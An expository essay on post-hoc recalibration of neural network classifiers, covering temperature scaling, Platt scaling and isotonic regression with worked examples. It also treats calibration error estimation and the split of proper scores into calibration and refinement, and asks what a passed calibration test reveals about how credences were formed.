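# Post-hoc recalibration of neural networks and what it shows about calibration as evidence

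## What calibration measures and why its source is in question

A neural network classifier usually gives a probability with each answer, such as 0.92 that a photograph shows a fox. The network is calibrated if those probabilities match how often its answers are right, so that about 92 of every 100 answers given at 0.92 are correct. Many networks are not calibrated after training, often because their probabilities are too high. In post-hoc recalibration, the usual remedy, an engineer leaves the trained network unchanged and fits a small correction to its outputs, using labelled examples held out from training.

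In the best-known case, from image recognition, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour photographs in 100 categories. Their paper, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, reports that the network chose the wrong category for 27.83% of 10,000 test images. Its confidence differed from its accuracy by 16.53 percentage points on average, mostly because its confidence was too high. They then used 5,000 held-out labelled images to choose a single number, which takes a fraction of a second, and divided all the network's internal scores by it. The average gap fell to 1.26 points. The network's weights didn't change, and it still got 27.83% of the images wrong, because dividing every score by the same positive number leaves the highest score highest.

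The same method also works on language models. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) had six open-weight models decide whether to flag about 1,400 pieces of content as unsafe. All six were overconfident. Adjusting each model's confidence with a single number, fitted on half the items, cut the calibration gap on the other half by a factor of between 2.8 and 6.0 without changing any decisions. The gains are not always this large. In *CalArena*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) ran nearly 2,000 recalibration experiments and found clear improvement for image classifiers but little for classical models trained on tabular data. Overconfidence is also not a fixed trait of neural networks. *The Calibration Generalization Gap* (2022) recounts that researchers found the networks of 2017 poorly calibrated, while others argued in 2021 that the networks of that year were calibrated.

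Recalibration took the CIFAR-100 network from failing a calibration test to passing it without changing any weights, so the network processed images the same way before and after. This matters to anyone who must decide whether to rely on a forecaster without being able to inspect how it works. A hospital buying a diagnostic system, for example, may have only the system's track record. If diagnoses given a probability of 0.9 were correct nine times in ten, that seems to be a reason to think the system handles evidence well. The CIFAR-100 case raises the question of what the hospital can conclude from a passed calibration test about how the system arrived at its probabilities.

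### From scores to credences

In philosophy, a credence is a degree of confidence in a proposition, from 0 to 1. A neural network's credence is a probability it outputs, whether or not the network has beliefs. Credence formation is the process that produces a particular credence from evidence or training.

A classifier network arrives at its credences in two steps. It first produces a score, the logit, which can be any real number. For a yes-or-no question the sigmoid function then converts the logit z into a probability:

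σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a logit of 2 gives 0.88 and a logit of −2 gives 0.12. The inverse is z = log(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. With more than two possible labels, the network produces one logit for each, and the softmax function converts them to probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit, then divides each result by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1. Logits of 3, 1 and 0 become 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Halving the logits changes the probabilities to 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14, which lowers confidence in the most probable label without changing which label that is. The correction in the CIFAR-100 case was of this kind.

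Calibration has a compact definition:

P(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1

A forecaster is calibrated if, among all the cases to which it assigns confidence p, the share that turn out correct is p. This share depends on the population of cases, so a forecaster that is calibrated on one stream of cases may not be calibrated on another. When there are 100 possible labels, this definition covers only the label with the highest probability. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025), a study of large pretrained models, adopts this top-label version as more practical than full calibration, which also requires the probabilities of the other labels to match their frequencies.

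Researchers check calibration with a reliability diagram, which plots confidence on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency of correct answers on the vertical axis. The points lie on the diagonal if a network is calibrated and fall below it if the network is overconfident. The diagram does not show how many cases each point represents, so a large gap below the diagonal may come from only a handful of cases.

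### Ten forecasts scored by hand

Suppose a forecaster assigns probabilities to ten statements, and someone then checks which of them are true.

| Case | Forecast | True? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | yes |
| 2 | 0.92 | yes |
| 3 | 0.90 | no |
| 4 | 0.88 | yes |
| 5 | 0.86 | yes |
| 6 | 0.34 | no |
| 7 | 0.32 | yes |
| 8 | 0.30 | no |
| 9 | 0.28 | yes |
| 10 | 0.26 | no |

No two forecasts are equal, so we can't take all the statements given 0.9 and count how many are true. The standard solution is to sort the forecasts into bins, here one for the five high forecasts and one for the five low ones. The high forecasts average 0.90, and four of the five statements are true, a frequency of 0.80. The low forecasts average 0.30, and two of the five statements are true, a frequency of 0.40. In each bin the average forecast differs from the frequency by 0.10, and the forecasts are too close to 0 or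 1.

The expected calibration error, or ECE, averages these gaps and weights each bin by its share of the cases:

ECE = Σ (cases in bin / all cases) × |observed frequency − average forecast|

In this example, the ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.10. The 16.53% and 1.26% in the CIFAR-100 case are also ECEs, computed over 15 bins with the network's confidence in the label it predicts as the forecast.

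AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen true case has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen false one. The table's six true statements and four false ones form 24 pairs, and the true statement has the higher forecast in 17 of them. The AUROC is therefore 17/24, or 0.71, where 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect sorting. Halving every forecast in the table would leave the AUROC at 0.71, because it depends only on the order of the forecasts.

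The two remaining measures score each forecast separately. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting true as 1 and false as 0. For the table it is 0.211. Log loss is the average of −log(probability given to what happened), which is 0.621 for the table. It penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. Case 3 alone accounts for more than a third of the total log loss, and a forecast of 0 for something that then happens makes it infinite. Berta and colleagues rank recalibration methods by Brier score for this reason. In the CIFAR-100 case, log loss fell from 1.4978 to 1.0442 after the correction.

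The Brier score and log loss are both proper scoring rules. A rule is proper, in the standard definition that Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, use, if no forecast has a lower expected penalty than the true probability, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a higher one. For the Brier score a line of algebra is enough. If an event has true probability q and the forecast is p, the expected penalty is

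q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

If an event has probability q, a forecast of p has an expected Brier score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster can affect only the first term, which is zero only when p = q. If the penalty were instead the plain distance between forecast and outcome, exaggeration would be rewarded. With q = 0.7, an honest forecast of 0.7 would have an average penalty of 0.42, while a forecast of 1 would average 0.30. A proper score removes this incentive, but it penalizes poor sorting of cases (refinement error) as well as miscalibration, so a good Brier score does not by itself establish good calibration.

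### Why a low ECE is uncertain evidence

The ECE of 0.10 uses two bins, and the same forecasts and outcomes can give a different value with another number of bins. With one bin, the average forecast is 0.60 and six of the ten statements are true, so the ECE is 0. With ten bins of equal width, it is 0.13. With fifty bins, each forecast has its own bin and the ECE is 0.36.

Binning introduces two different errors. Wide bins let opposite mistakes cancel, and collecting more data does not fix this. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) gives the example of a forecaster who predicts 1/4 or 3/4, equally often, for tosses of a fair coin. Every forecast is off by 1/4, yet one bin covering them all shows an error of zero. Narrow bins tend to inflate the error, because each frequency rests on few cases and differs from the true one by chance. The formula takes the absolute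 value of each gap, so these chance differences do not average out. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) point out in *V-ECE* that the ECE computed from a sample is positive even for a perfectly calibrated model.

If a forecaster says 0.8 a hundred times and the true chance is 0.8, the observed frequency will typically miss by about 0.03. By the same rough calculation, a perfectly calibrated network tested on 10,000 images in 15 bins could show an ECE of up to about 1.5 percentage points on average, depending on how its confidences spread over the bins. The corrected CIFAR-100 network scored 1.26, which is compatible with perfect calibration but also with a modest error hidden by the binning. The original network's 16.53 is far too large to be due to chance.

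To find out how often the estimates mislead in practice, Berta, Braun and colleagues needed classifiers whose true calibration error was known, which it never is with real data. They took the outputs of real classifiers for tabular data, fitted a model of how outcomes depended on those outputs, and drew new labels from that model, so its probabilities were correct by construction. For two-class problems, most of the estimators that, like ordinary ECE, estimate outcome frequencies from the same points they evaluate overestimated the true error on 69 to 98% of the draws. Many of these classifiers were close to calibrated (the median true error was 0.012), which is when calibration error is hardest to estimate.

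Choosing the number of bins well helps up to a point. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (Kipnis, 2026) gives an example with 5,000 observations and a forecaster of a continuous quantity whose errors swing back and forth 50 times across the probability scale. The true error is 0.127. With 50 bins, each swing cancels exactly, hiding the error. With more than 303 bins, the observations are spread so thinly that even the best test cannot keep its combined rate of false alarms and misses down to 10% in the worst case. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found in simulations that the bin count with the least bias grows with the sample. Even at the optimal bin count, the error of a binned estimate shrinks only with the cube root of the sample size, according to *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024), so halving it takes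 about eight times as many cases.

An ECE is hard to interpret without the bins and the number of cases. Hu's figures are a better example. For Llama-3.1-8B, the worst calibrated of the six language models before correction, Hu reports an ECE of 0.368, with a 95% interval from 0.343 to 0.395, and 0.367 when the bins hold equal numbers of cases. Because the ECE is so large and barely changes with the binning, the miscalibration is real.

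### Match, information and origin

People may trust a forecaster because its probabilities match observed frequencies, because they carry information about individual cases, or because a good process produced them. These reasons are easy to confuse.

A forecaster who answers 0.6 to every statement in the table matches frequencies perfectly, since six of the ten are true, but the answers are useless for telling one statement from another, and the AUROC is 0.5. Berta and colleagues note in *CalArena* that the easiest way to calibrate any classifier, at least roughly, is to replace all its outputs with the overall frequency in the calibration set, the labelled examples used to fit the correction. This discards everything the classifier had learned about particular cases. The forecaster in the table is worse calibrated but much more useful, with a Brier score of 0.211 against 0.24 for the constant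 answer (lower is better). Hu's results include a less artificial mismatch between calibration and usefulness. Among the five models in the main ranking, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE before any correction but let through the largest share of harmful content, 54%.

ECE, AUROC, the Brier score and log loss are all computed from a list of forecasts and a list of outcomes, so they don't measure how the forecasts were produced. If one forecaster works out each credence from the evidence in the case and another copies the first one's answers, the two get identical scores on every measure. Anyone who thinks better of the first forecaster has to know something besides the scores, or argue that a good record is more likely to come from one sort of process than from another.

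Recalibration complicates that argument because the credence being tested then has two sources. In the CIFAR-100 case, training on 45,000 images produced the logits, and a search over 5,000 more produced the number they are divided by. The calibration test measures only the combined result of training and the search. This is the basis of the separability argument, which holds that if an engineer can add calibration without changing the process that formed the credences, then calibration is weak evidence about that process.

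## How temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression work

Platt scaling, temperature scaling and isotonic regression each fit a recalibration map to the trained network's scores on the calibration set and the correct labels. The map is a function that turns each score into a corrected probability, and the network itself stays unchanged. The methods differ in the shapes the map can take, which affects how much labelled data they need and whether they change anything besides calibration.

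Engineers keep these examples out of training because a network is often well calibrated on its training examples but poorly calibrated on others, as Rahimi, Mensink and colleagues point out in *Post-hoc Calibration of Neural Networks by g-Layers* (2020). A map fitted to the training examples would therefore have little to correct.

### Platt scaling

Platt (1999) developed his method for support vector machines, not neural networks. A support vector machine gives each case a score and predicts yes if the score is positive and no if it is negative, but the score is not a probability. Platt trained the machine as usual and then fitted a sigmoid to its scores to convert them into probabilities. Training a similar classifier to produce probabilities directly would have lost the sparsity of support vector machines, which use only some of their training examples to make predictions.

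For a neural network the score is the logit z, and the corrected probability is

q = σ(az + b)

The slope a stretches or shrinks the logits, and the intercept b moves them all up or down by the same amount. For example, with a = 0.5 and b = −1, a logit of 4 becomes 1, and the probability falls from 0.98 to 0.73. The engineer chooses the a and b that give the lowest log loss on the calibration set.

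The best a and b are easy to find. Lin, Lin and Weng prove in *A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines* that the log loss is a convex function of the two numbers, so a search that keeps moving downhill can't get stuck at a second-best answer. Because the correction includes an intercept, the corrected probabilities at the minimum have the same average as the labels. If 30% of the calibration examples are true, the corrected probabilities average 30%, even if the network's own probabilities averaged 50%.

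Even two numbers can overfit. If every true example in the calibration set has a higher logit than every false one, the log loss keeps falling as a grows, and the corrected probabilities approach 0 and 1. Platt's remedy was to replace the labels 1 and 0 with slightly less extreme targets:

- (N₊ + 1) / (N₊ + 2) for true examples
- 1 / (N₋ + 2) for false examples

Here N₊ and N₋ are the numbers of true and false examples in the calibration set. The target for a true example is 0.92 when there are ten true examples and 0.999 when there are a thousand, at which point the adjustment hardly matters.

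### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling, the correction that repaired the CIFAR-100 network, has no intercept. Its only fitted number is the divisor T, called the temperature:

q = softmax(z / T)

For a yes-or-no question, temperature scaling is Platt scaling with a = 1/T and b = 0. T = 1 leaves the network's probabilities unchanged, so a logit of 4 gives 0.98. The same logit gives 0.88 at T = 2 and 0.83 at T = 2.5. Temperatures below 1 make the probabilities more extreme. With K possible labels, a very high temperature brings every probability close to 1/K, and a temperature near 0 gives almost all the probability to the top label.

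Temperature scaling chooses the T that minimizes the average log loss on the calibration set. Suppose a network answers 100 yes-or-no questions, each time with a logit of 4 for its chosen answer, and gets 88 right. Its confidence is 0.98 every time, which is too high. The average log loss is 0.498 at T = 1, 0.367 at T = 2 and 0.376 at T = 2.5. The minimum is very close to T = 2, where the corrected confidence matches the observed frequency of 0.88. A real calibration set contains many different logits, so a single T usually fits some better than others.

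Guo and colleagues show that, with more than two labels, the best temperature makes the average logit of the correct label equal to the average logit over all labels, weighted by the corrected probabilities. An overconfident network puts too much probability on its highest-scoring labels, which makes the weighted average too high. Raising T lowers it by moving probability towards lower-scoring labels, until the two averages are equal.

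Temperature scaling can't correct a network that leans towards one answer, because T only changes the scale of the logits. If a network's logits for "yes" are all one unit too high, a case that should have a logit of 0 gets a logit of 1. No temperature brings it back to 0, but Platt scaling can with b = −1.

### Isotonic regression

Bianca Zadrozny and Charles Elkan proposed isotonic regression as a recalibration method in 2002. It assumes only that a higher score should never mean a lower probability, so the correction doesn't have to be a sigmoid or any other particular shape. The engineer picks the map with the lowest squared error on the calibration set from all those that satisfy this condition.

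The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm finds this map. It sorts the calibration examples by score and begins with each label as its own estimate. Wherever an estimate is lower than the one before it, the algorithm merges the two and replaces both with their average. It repeats this, merging whole groups where necessary, until the estimates never decrease. With six examples, it takes two merges:

| | | | | | | |
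|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Label | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After the first merge | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After the second merge | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |

The example with score 0.3 is true and the next one is false, so the algorithm averages their labels, 1 and 0, to 1/2. The example after that is also false, and 0 is lower than 1/2, so it joins the group and the average falls to 1/3. The remaining estimates are already in order.

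The result is a step function that gives a new case with a score of 0.5 a probability of 1/3. A case with a score of 0.95 gets a probability of 1, based on only two examples. If that case turns out to be false, its log loss is infinite.

When there are many labels, engineers usually fit a separate isotonic regression for each label against all the others. The corrected probabilities no longer add up to 1, so the engineers divide each one by their total.

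### Effects on rankings and decisions

Temperature scaling keeps the order of the labels within each case, so accuracy doesn't change. For yes-or-no questions, it also keeps the order of the cases by predicted probability and leaves a probability of 0.5 unchanged, so decisions made at that threshold stay the same.

With three or more labels, however, temperature scaling can change which of two cases has the higher confidence. Suppose a network produces logits of (3, 2, −20) for one image and (2, 0, 0) for another. At T = 1, its confidence in the top label is 0.73 for the first image and 0.79 for the second. At T = 4, it is 0.56 for the first and 0.45 for the second. The first image has only one plausible alternative to the top label, so confidence is still above 1/2 at this temperature. The second has two, so confidence is falling towards 1/3. If a hospital sends the least confident tenth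 of its diagnoses to a specialist, changing the temperature could therefore affect which patients the specialist sees, even though every diagnosis stays the same.

Platt scaling preserves the order of the cases, and therefore the AUROC, as long as a is positive. A negative a reverses the order, which happens only if higher scores went with fewer true cases in the calibration set. Even when the order is preserved, the intercept b can move cases across the 0.5 threshold. With a = 0.5 and b = −1, a logit of 1 becomes −0.5, and the probability falls from 0.73 to 0.38. Every case with a logit between 0 and 2 changes from yes to no. Lowering the threshold to σ(−1), or about 0.27, keeps the old decisions, because the map sends the old threshold of 0.5 to that value.

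Isotonic regression never reverses the order of two cases, but it creates ties. In the example above, the scores 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6 all become 1/3, so anyone who sees only the corrected probabilities can't tell these cases apart. The case with score 0.6 also falls below the 0.5 threshold, which changes its predicted label. With many labels and a separate step function for each, the top label and the accuracy can also change.

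### The 2017 comparison

Guo and colleagues compared six recalibration methods on 19 combinations of network and dataset. The image datasets covered bird species, car models, house numbers and the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. On the text datasets, the networks classified news articles by topic and film reviews by sentiment. The calibration sets had 872 to 25,000 examples.

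Two of the methods are extensions of Platt scaling to many labels. Matrix scaling multiplies the list of logits by a matrix and adds an intercept for each label, so the corrected logit for "fox" can depend on the logit for "wolf". Vector scaling gives each label only its own multiplier and intercept. Guo and colleagues also tested histogram binning, which divides the probabilities into bins and replaces each one with the frequency of true cases in its bin. For the 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, they found:

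| Method | Numbers fitted | ECE | Wrong labels | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0 | 16.53% | 27.83% | 1.498 |
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 1.26% | 27.83% | 1.044 |
| Vector scaling | 200 | 1.32% | 27.82% | 1.049 |
| Histogram binning | one per bin for each label | 2.66% | 34.78% | 1.438 |
| Isotonic regression | one per step for each label | 4.99% | 28.41% | 1.207 |
| Matrix scaling | 10,100 | 25.49% | 38.77% | 2.564 |

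Temperature scaling, which fits one parameter, did best, and matrix scaling, which fits 10,100, did worse than no correction. Histogram binning had a lower ECE than isotonic regression but raised the error rate by seven percentage points, so comparing the two by ECE alone would have favoured the one that did more harm to accuracy.

Temperature scaling reduced the ECE in 18 of the 19 combinations. The exception was a collection of Reuters news articles on which the network was already well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.85% before the correction and 0.91% after. Temperature scaling had the lowest ECE in 10 of the 15 image combinations and was within about 0.6 percentage points of the best method in the other five. Guo and colleagues therefore slightly overstate their results when they write that it beat every other method on the image datasets.

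Vector scaling can fit a different multiplier for each label, but it gave nearly the same result as temperature scaling. Guo and colleagues found that the fitted multipliers were almost equal, which made the two methods effectively the same. They concluded that the miscalibration was "intrinsically low dimensional". Although the network had 100 outputs, most of the error came from logits that were all too large by about the same factor.

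This explains why such a simple correction worked so well. It doesn't mean that every network has this kind of error. It also doesn't mean that all the images needed the same correction, because vector scaling can vary the correction between labels but not between images with the same label.

### Corrections that vary from case to case

Joy, Pinto and colleagues (2022), in *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration*, found that images in CIFAR-10, a ten-category relative of CIFAR-100, varied widely in how much they contributed to a 50-layer network's calibration error. The network was badly overconfident on a small but significant share of the images and underconfident on others. A single fitted temperature is usually above 1, so it lowers confidence on every image, including those where confidence should rise. Joy and colleagues trained a small additional network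 to choose a temperature for each image from the main network's internal features. This improved calibration over a single temperature and left accuracy unchanged, because all the labels for an image still share one temperature.

In *Parameterized Temperature Scaling for Boosting the Expressive Power in Post-Hoc Uncertainty Calibration*, Tomani, Cremers and Buettner (2021) used a tiny network with about 90 fitted parameters to compute a temperature for each case from its ten highest logits alone. They tested this method on ImageNet with architectures including MobileNetV2, a compact network for mobile devices. For a 152-layer network, the ECE was 6.39% before any correction, 2.17% with a single temperature and 0.97% with their method.

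For MobileNetV2, a single temperature raised the ECE from 2.98% to 5.91%, while the more flexible map reduced it to 1.43%. This can happen because the engineer fits T by log loss, which with 1,000 labels depends on how the network spreads probability over the wrong labels as well as on its top choice. ECE depends only on the top choice. The fitted temperature can't increase the log loss on the calibration set, because T = 1 is always an option, but it can increase the ECE. Tomani and colleagues attribute their map's gains to its flexibility, but they also fitted it by squared error rather than log loss, so flexibility may not explain the whole difference.

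Rahimi and colleagues added up to five small layers after the network's logits and trained only those layers. On the 110-layer CIFAR-100 network, their bin-free measure of calibration error fell from 18.5% to 1.5% with a single temperature. It fell to 0.5% with three added layers, but was between 1.3% and 1.6% with one, two or four. A single temperature was about as good as most of the versions with added layers, and an engineer wouldn't have known in advance that three layers would do best.

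These studies qualify the 2017 conclusion but don't overturn it. On most of the image networks, a single temperature removed most of the calibration error, and more flexible maps removed some of the rest. MobileNetV2 is a clear exception, and it was already fairly well calibrated. A single temperature seems to work best on a network that is strongly and uniformly overconfident, as many were in 2017.

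### How much labelled data each method needs

A calibration set has to be large enough to determine every number in the map. In the example of 100 answers with 88 correct, the observed frequency has a standard error of about 0.03, so the fitted temperature could easily have been anywhere from 1.7 to 2.4 instead of 2. With 10,000 answers, the range is 1.98 to 2.04. A few hundred examples are enough to correct a large error, but not to estimate the temperature precisely. Platt scaling needs somewhat more examples, including enough of both true and false cases. If only ten of 5,000 cases are true, the intercept is poorly determined.

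Isotonic regression needs much more data because each step of the staircase is an average over only the examples in that step. With enough training data, this flexibility is an advantage, and isotonic regression works better than Platt scaling, according to Wikipedia's *Platt scaling*, which cites a 2005 comparison by Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana. Getting enough data is harder when there are many labels. A calibration set of 5,000 images has about 500 of each label in CIFAR-10 but only 50 of each in CIFAR-100. For the 110-layer network, Guo and colleagues found that isotonic regression left an ECE of 0.81% on CIFAR-10, about the same as temperature scaling, but 4.99% on CIFAR-100, four times as much as temperature scaling.

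The same problem is more severe on ImageNet. Tomani and colleagues had 12,500 calibration images for 1,000 labels, or about 12 per label. Fitting a separate step function for each label slightly raised the ECE of the 50-layer network, from 6.26% to 6.60%, and more than doubled that of MobileNetV2. Even with the 25,000 calibration images that Guo and colleagues had, histogram binning raised the error rate on ImageNet from about 22% to 48%.

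Matrix scaling had two parameters to fit for every calibration image on CIFAR-100, so its failure there is unsurprising. A map's structure also matters. Tomani and colleagues report that their map, which has about 90 parameters, needs no more data than simpler methods. It can only choose a temperature, so it can't change how the network ranks the labels.

For this reason, engineers often choose a simple map when data is scarce. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*, ruled out isotonic regression and histogram binning because these tend to overfit on the small benchmarks common in software engineering. They gained flexibility instead by sorting examples into clusters and fitting a separate Platt map to each, which worked better than a single map for the 14 language models they tested.

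### Guarantees for binning but not for scaling

With unlimited data and no restriction on the shape of the recalibration map, recalibration always succeeds. Rahimi and colleagues prove that if a map has the lowest expected log loss of all functions of the network's outputs, the corrected outputs are calibrated. If only 70% of the cases the map assigned 0.8 were true, changing 0.8 to 0.7 would reduce the loss, so the map couldn't have had the lowest loss. The proof holds for any network, even a poor or half-trained one.

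With a finite calibration set, which is all an engineer has, scaling and binning differ in what can be guaranteed. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, studied guarantees that hold for any network and any source of data, as long as the calibration examples and the new cases come from the same source. They proved that neither Platt scaling nor temperature scaling can have a useful guarantee of this kind, even with unlimited calibration examples.

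Calibration is hard to guarantee when a network can give every case a different score. Suppose that each case has a 50% chance of being a yes, whatever its score. Now suppose instead that each score has a fixed answer, yes or no, with no pattern across the scores. If no two calibration examples share a score, the calibration set looks like a random mixture of yes and no in both situations. A corrected probability of 0.5 would be right in the first situation and wrong by 0.5 in the second. Platt and temperature scaling turn different scores into different probabilities, so they can't avoid the problem by grouping cases together. Gupta and colleagues show that any guarantee for such a map that holds with 90% probability must allow an error of at least 0.2.

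The second situation is rare in real networks, because predictions with similar scores usually have similar chances of being true. The theorem is compatible with the good results of temperature scaling on image networks, but it means those results depend on frequency changing smoothly with score. An engineer who uses scaling has to assume that it does.

Histogram binning doesn't need the assumption because many cases share each corrected probability, and the engineer can count how many of them are true. For bins chosen in advance, Gupta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − α, the following bound holds for all B bins at once:

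|true frequency − observed frequency| ≤ √(2V ln(3B/α) / N) + 3 ln(3B/α) / N

N is the number of calibration examples in the bin, and V is the variance of their labels, which is at most 0.25. With ten bins and α = 0.1, the corrected probability for a bin with 1,000 examples is within about 0.07 of the true frequency. With 100 examples, the bound is 0.34, which is too loose to be very useful. Isotonic regression also groups cases, so the impossibility proof doesn't apply to it, but Gupta and colleagues prove a guarantee only for binning.

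Engineers usually choose the bins from the calibration scores so that each bin has about the same number of examples. The earlier proof for this version required them to split the calibration set, using one part to choose the bins and the other to estimate the frequencies. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting*, calculated that with ten bins, this proof requires about 17,500 examples for a 90% chance that a new case's probability is within 0.1 of the true frequency. They then proved that splitting is unnecessary. Once a bin's edges are set at particular calibration scores, the examples between them behave like fresh random draws from that range, so their labels still give a fair estimate of the frequency. On a dataset of credit defaults with 1,000 calibration examples, about 79% of predictions were within 0.05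 of the observed test frequency when they used the whole set for both steps, compared with 63% when they split it.

A guarantee about a randomly chosen new case can hold even when one bin is poorly calibrated. Gupta and Ramdas give the example of a classifier that outputs 0.2 for 90% of cases, of which 30% are true, and 0.8 for the rest, of which 60% are true. For 90% of cases the output is within 0.1 of the true frequency, but the high outputs, which may matter most, are off by 0.2. The bound for bins chosen in advance is stronger here because it covers every bin.

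*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) combines Platt scaling with binning. The engineer first fits a Platt-type map, then divides its outputs into bins and replaces each output with the average for its bin. Averages of smooth outputs vary less than averages of yes-or-no labels, so the method needs fewer examples than ordinary binning. According to the paper, the number needed to reach an error of ε with B bins grows roughly as B + 1/ε², compared with roughly B/ε² for ordinary binning. But the guarantee is only relative to the best map of the chosen type, so if no Platt-type map fits the network well, the binned version may not either.

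In tests by Tomani and colleagues, this combined method had a higher ECE than temperature scaling on three of five ImageNet networks, by about 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points. It had a lower ECE on the other two, including MobileNetV2, where its ECE was 1.52% compared with 5.91% for temperature scaling.

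## What recalibration removes and what it leaves

The Brier score is the sum of two terms, one for poor calibration and one for poor sorting of cases. A recalibration map can remove the calibration term but can't reduce the sorting term.

### Splitting the Brier score

Suppose three forecasters give probabilities for the same 200 statements, half of which are true.

- A says 0.9 for 100 statements, of which 70 are true, and 0.1 for the other 100, of which 30 are true.
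- B says 0.5 for every statement.
- C says 0.7 wherever A says 0.9, and 0.3 wherever A says 0.1.

In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) treat forecasting as two tasks: sorting cases into groups and choosing a number for each group. A and C sort the statements into the same groups but choose different numbers. B puts all the statements in one group.

Consider a group of cases that all have the forecast p, and let f be the share that come true. The algebra that showed the Brier score to be proper also gives the group's mean squared error, with f in place of the true probability:

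f(1 − p)² + (1 − f)p² = (p − f)² + f(1 − f)

Averaging over the groups, with each group weighted by its share w of the cases, gives

Brier score = Σ w(p − f)² + Σ w f(1 − f)

The first sum is the calibration error, the mean squared gap between forecast and frequency. (ECE averages the same gaps without squaring them.) The second sum is the refinement error. It doesn't contain p, so it depends only on how the forecaster sorted the cases. It is zero if every group is entirely true or entirely false, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 if half the cases in every group are true.

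In A's first group, the forecast is 0.9 and the frequency 0.7, so the squared gap is 0.04 and f(1 − f) is 0.21. The second group gives the same values. For all three forecasters, the results are:

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Refinement error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| B | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| C | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

A and B have the same Brier score, but recalibration can improve only A's. The logit of 0.9 is 2.20 and the logit of 0.7 is 0.85, so a temperature of about 2.6 changes A's 0.9 to 0.7 and its 0.1 to 0.3, which turns A into C. No recalibration map turns B into C. B assigns 0.5 to all 200 statements, and a map always gives the same output for the same input, so it could only replace 0.5 with another number shared by all 200.

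This makes the separability argument more precise. C's perfect calibration could have come from C itself, or an engineer could have produced it by adjusting A. But such an adjustment can't explain why C's refinement error is lower than B's, because lowering that error requires distinguishing more likely statements from less likely ones.

### Other proper scoring rules

The split is much older than modern neural networks. Frederick Sanders published it in a meteorology journal in 1963, and later authors extended it from the Brier score to every proper scoring rule. Let L(p, f) be the average penalty in a group with forecast p and frequency f. Then

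L(p, f) = [L(p, f) − L(f, f)] + L(f, f)

The part in brackets is the calibration error. It is never negative, because under a proper rule no forecast has a lower expected penalty than the true frequency. The last term is the refinement error, which again doesn't contain p. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2025) gives the proof for any number of possible outcomes.

Under log loss, A scores 0.765, of which 0.154 is calibration error and 0.611 is refinement error. B scores 0.693, and C still does best at 0.611. A is now worse than B, although their Brier scores are equal, because log loss penalizes A's confident mistakes more heavily. Assigning each group its own frequency minimizes the loss under every proper scoring rule, so an engineer can correct A without knowing which rule a user prefers.

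Proper scoring rules can rank two ways of sorting differently. Suppose a fourth forecaster, D, is certain about 28 of the 200 statements, and right about all of them, but says 0.5 for the other 172, of which 86 are true. C and D are both perfectly calibrated. C has the lower refinement error under the Brier score, 0.21 against 0.215, while D has the lower one under log loss, 0.596 against 0.611. Foster and Hart give a similar example with the Brier score and another proper rule. But if one forecaster's groups are subdivisions of another's, the finer sorting is at least as good under every proper rule.

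### The lowest loss a map can reach

In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta and colleagues express both terms as the results of recalibration. If s is the network's output and g is any function applied to it, then

refinement error = min over g of Loss(g(s))

calibration error = Loss(s) − min over g of Loss(g(s))

Refinement error is the lowest expected loss that any function of the outputs can reach, and calibration error is the loss that the best such function removes. This function replaces each output with the fraction of cases with that output that are true. For A, it changes 0.9 to 0.7 and 0.1 to 0.3.

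An engineer can therefore estimate calibration error and refinement error by fitting a recalibration map and comparing the loss before and after. This works even with 100 labels, when binning whole lists of probabilities would leave almost every bin empty. For the CIFAR-100 network, temperature scaling reduced the log loss from 1.498 to 1.044. Apart from sampling error, the calibration error was at least 0.454 and the refinement error at most 1.044, since a better map might have removed more. Vector scaling did no better, so about 70% of the loss was probably refinement error, even though this network was badly overconfident.

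Berta and colleagues use temperature scaling because a search over every possible recalibration function would overfit. If a single temperature can't correct all of a network's calibration error, this method counts the rest as refinement error.

Berta and colleagues also describe a case in which one temperature is exactly right. True and false statements are equally common, the logits of the true ones follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation d, and those of the false ones follow a curve of the same width with mean −m. By Bayes' rule, the correct log odds for a logit z are 2mz/d², so the temperature

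T = d² / (2m)

removes all the calibration error. With m = 4 and d = 4, T is 2. Refinement error depends only on the ratio m/d, which measures how far apart the curves are relative to their width. Doubling every logit doubles both m and d, so the forecaster becomes more confident without getting any better at telling true statements from false ones. If one answer is more common than the other, the correction also needs an intercept, as in Platt scaling.

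### Which maps preserve refinement

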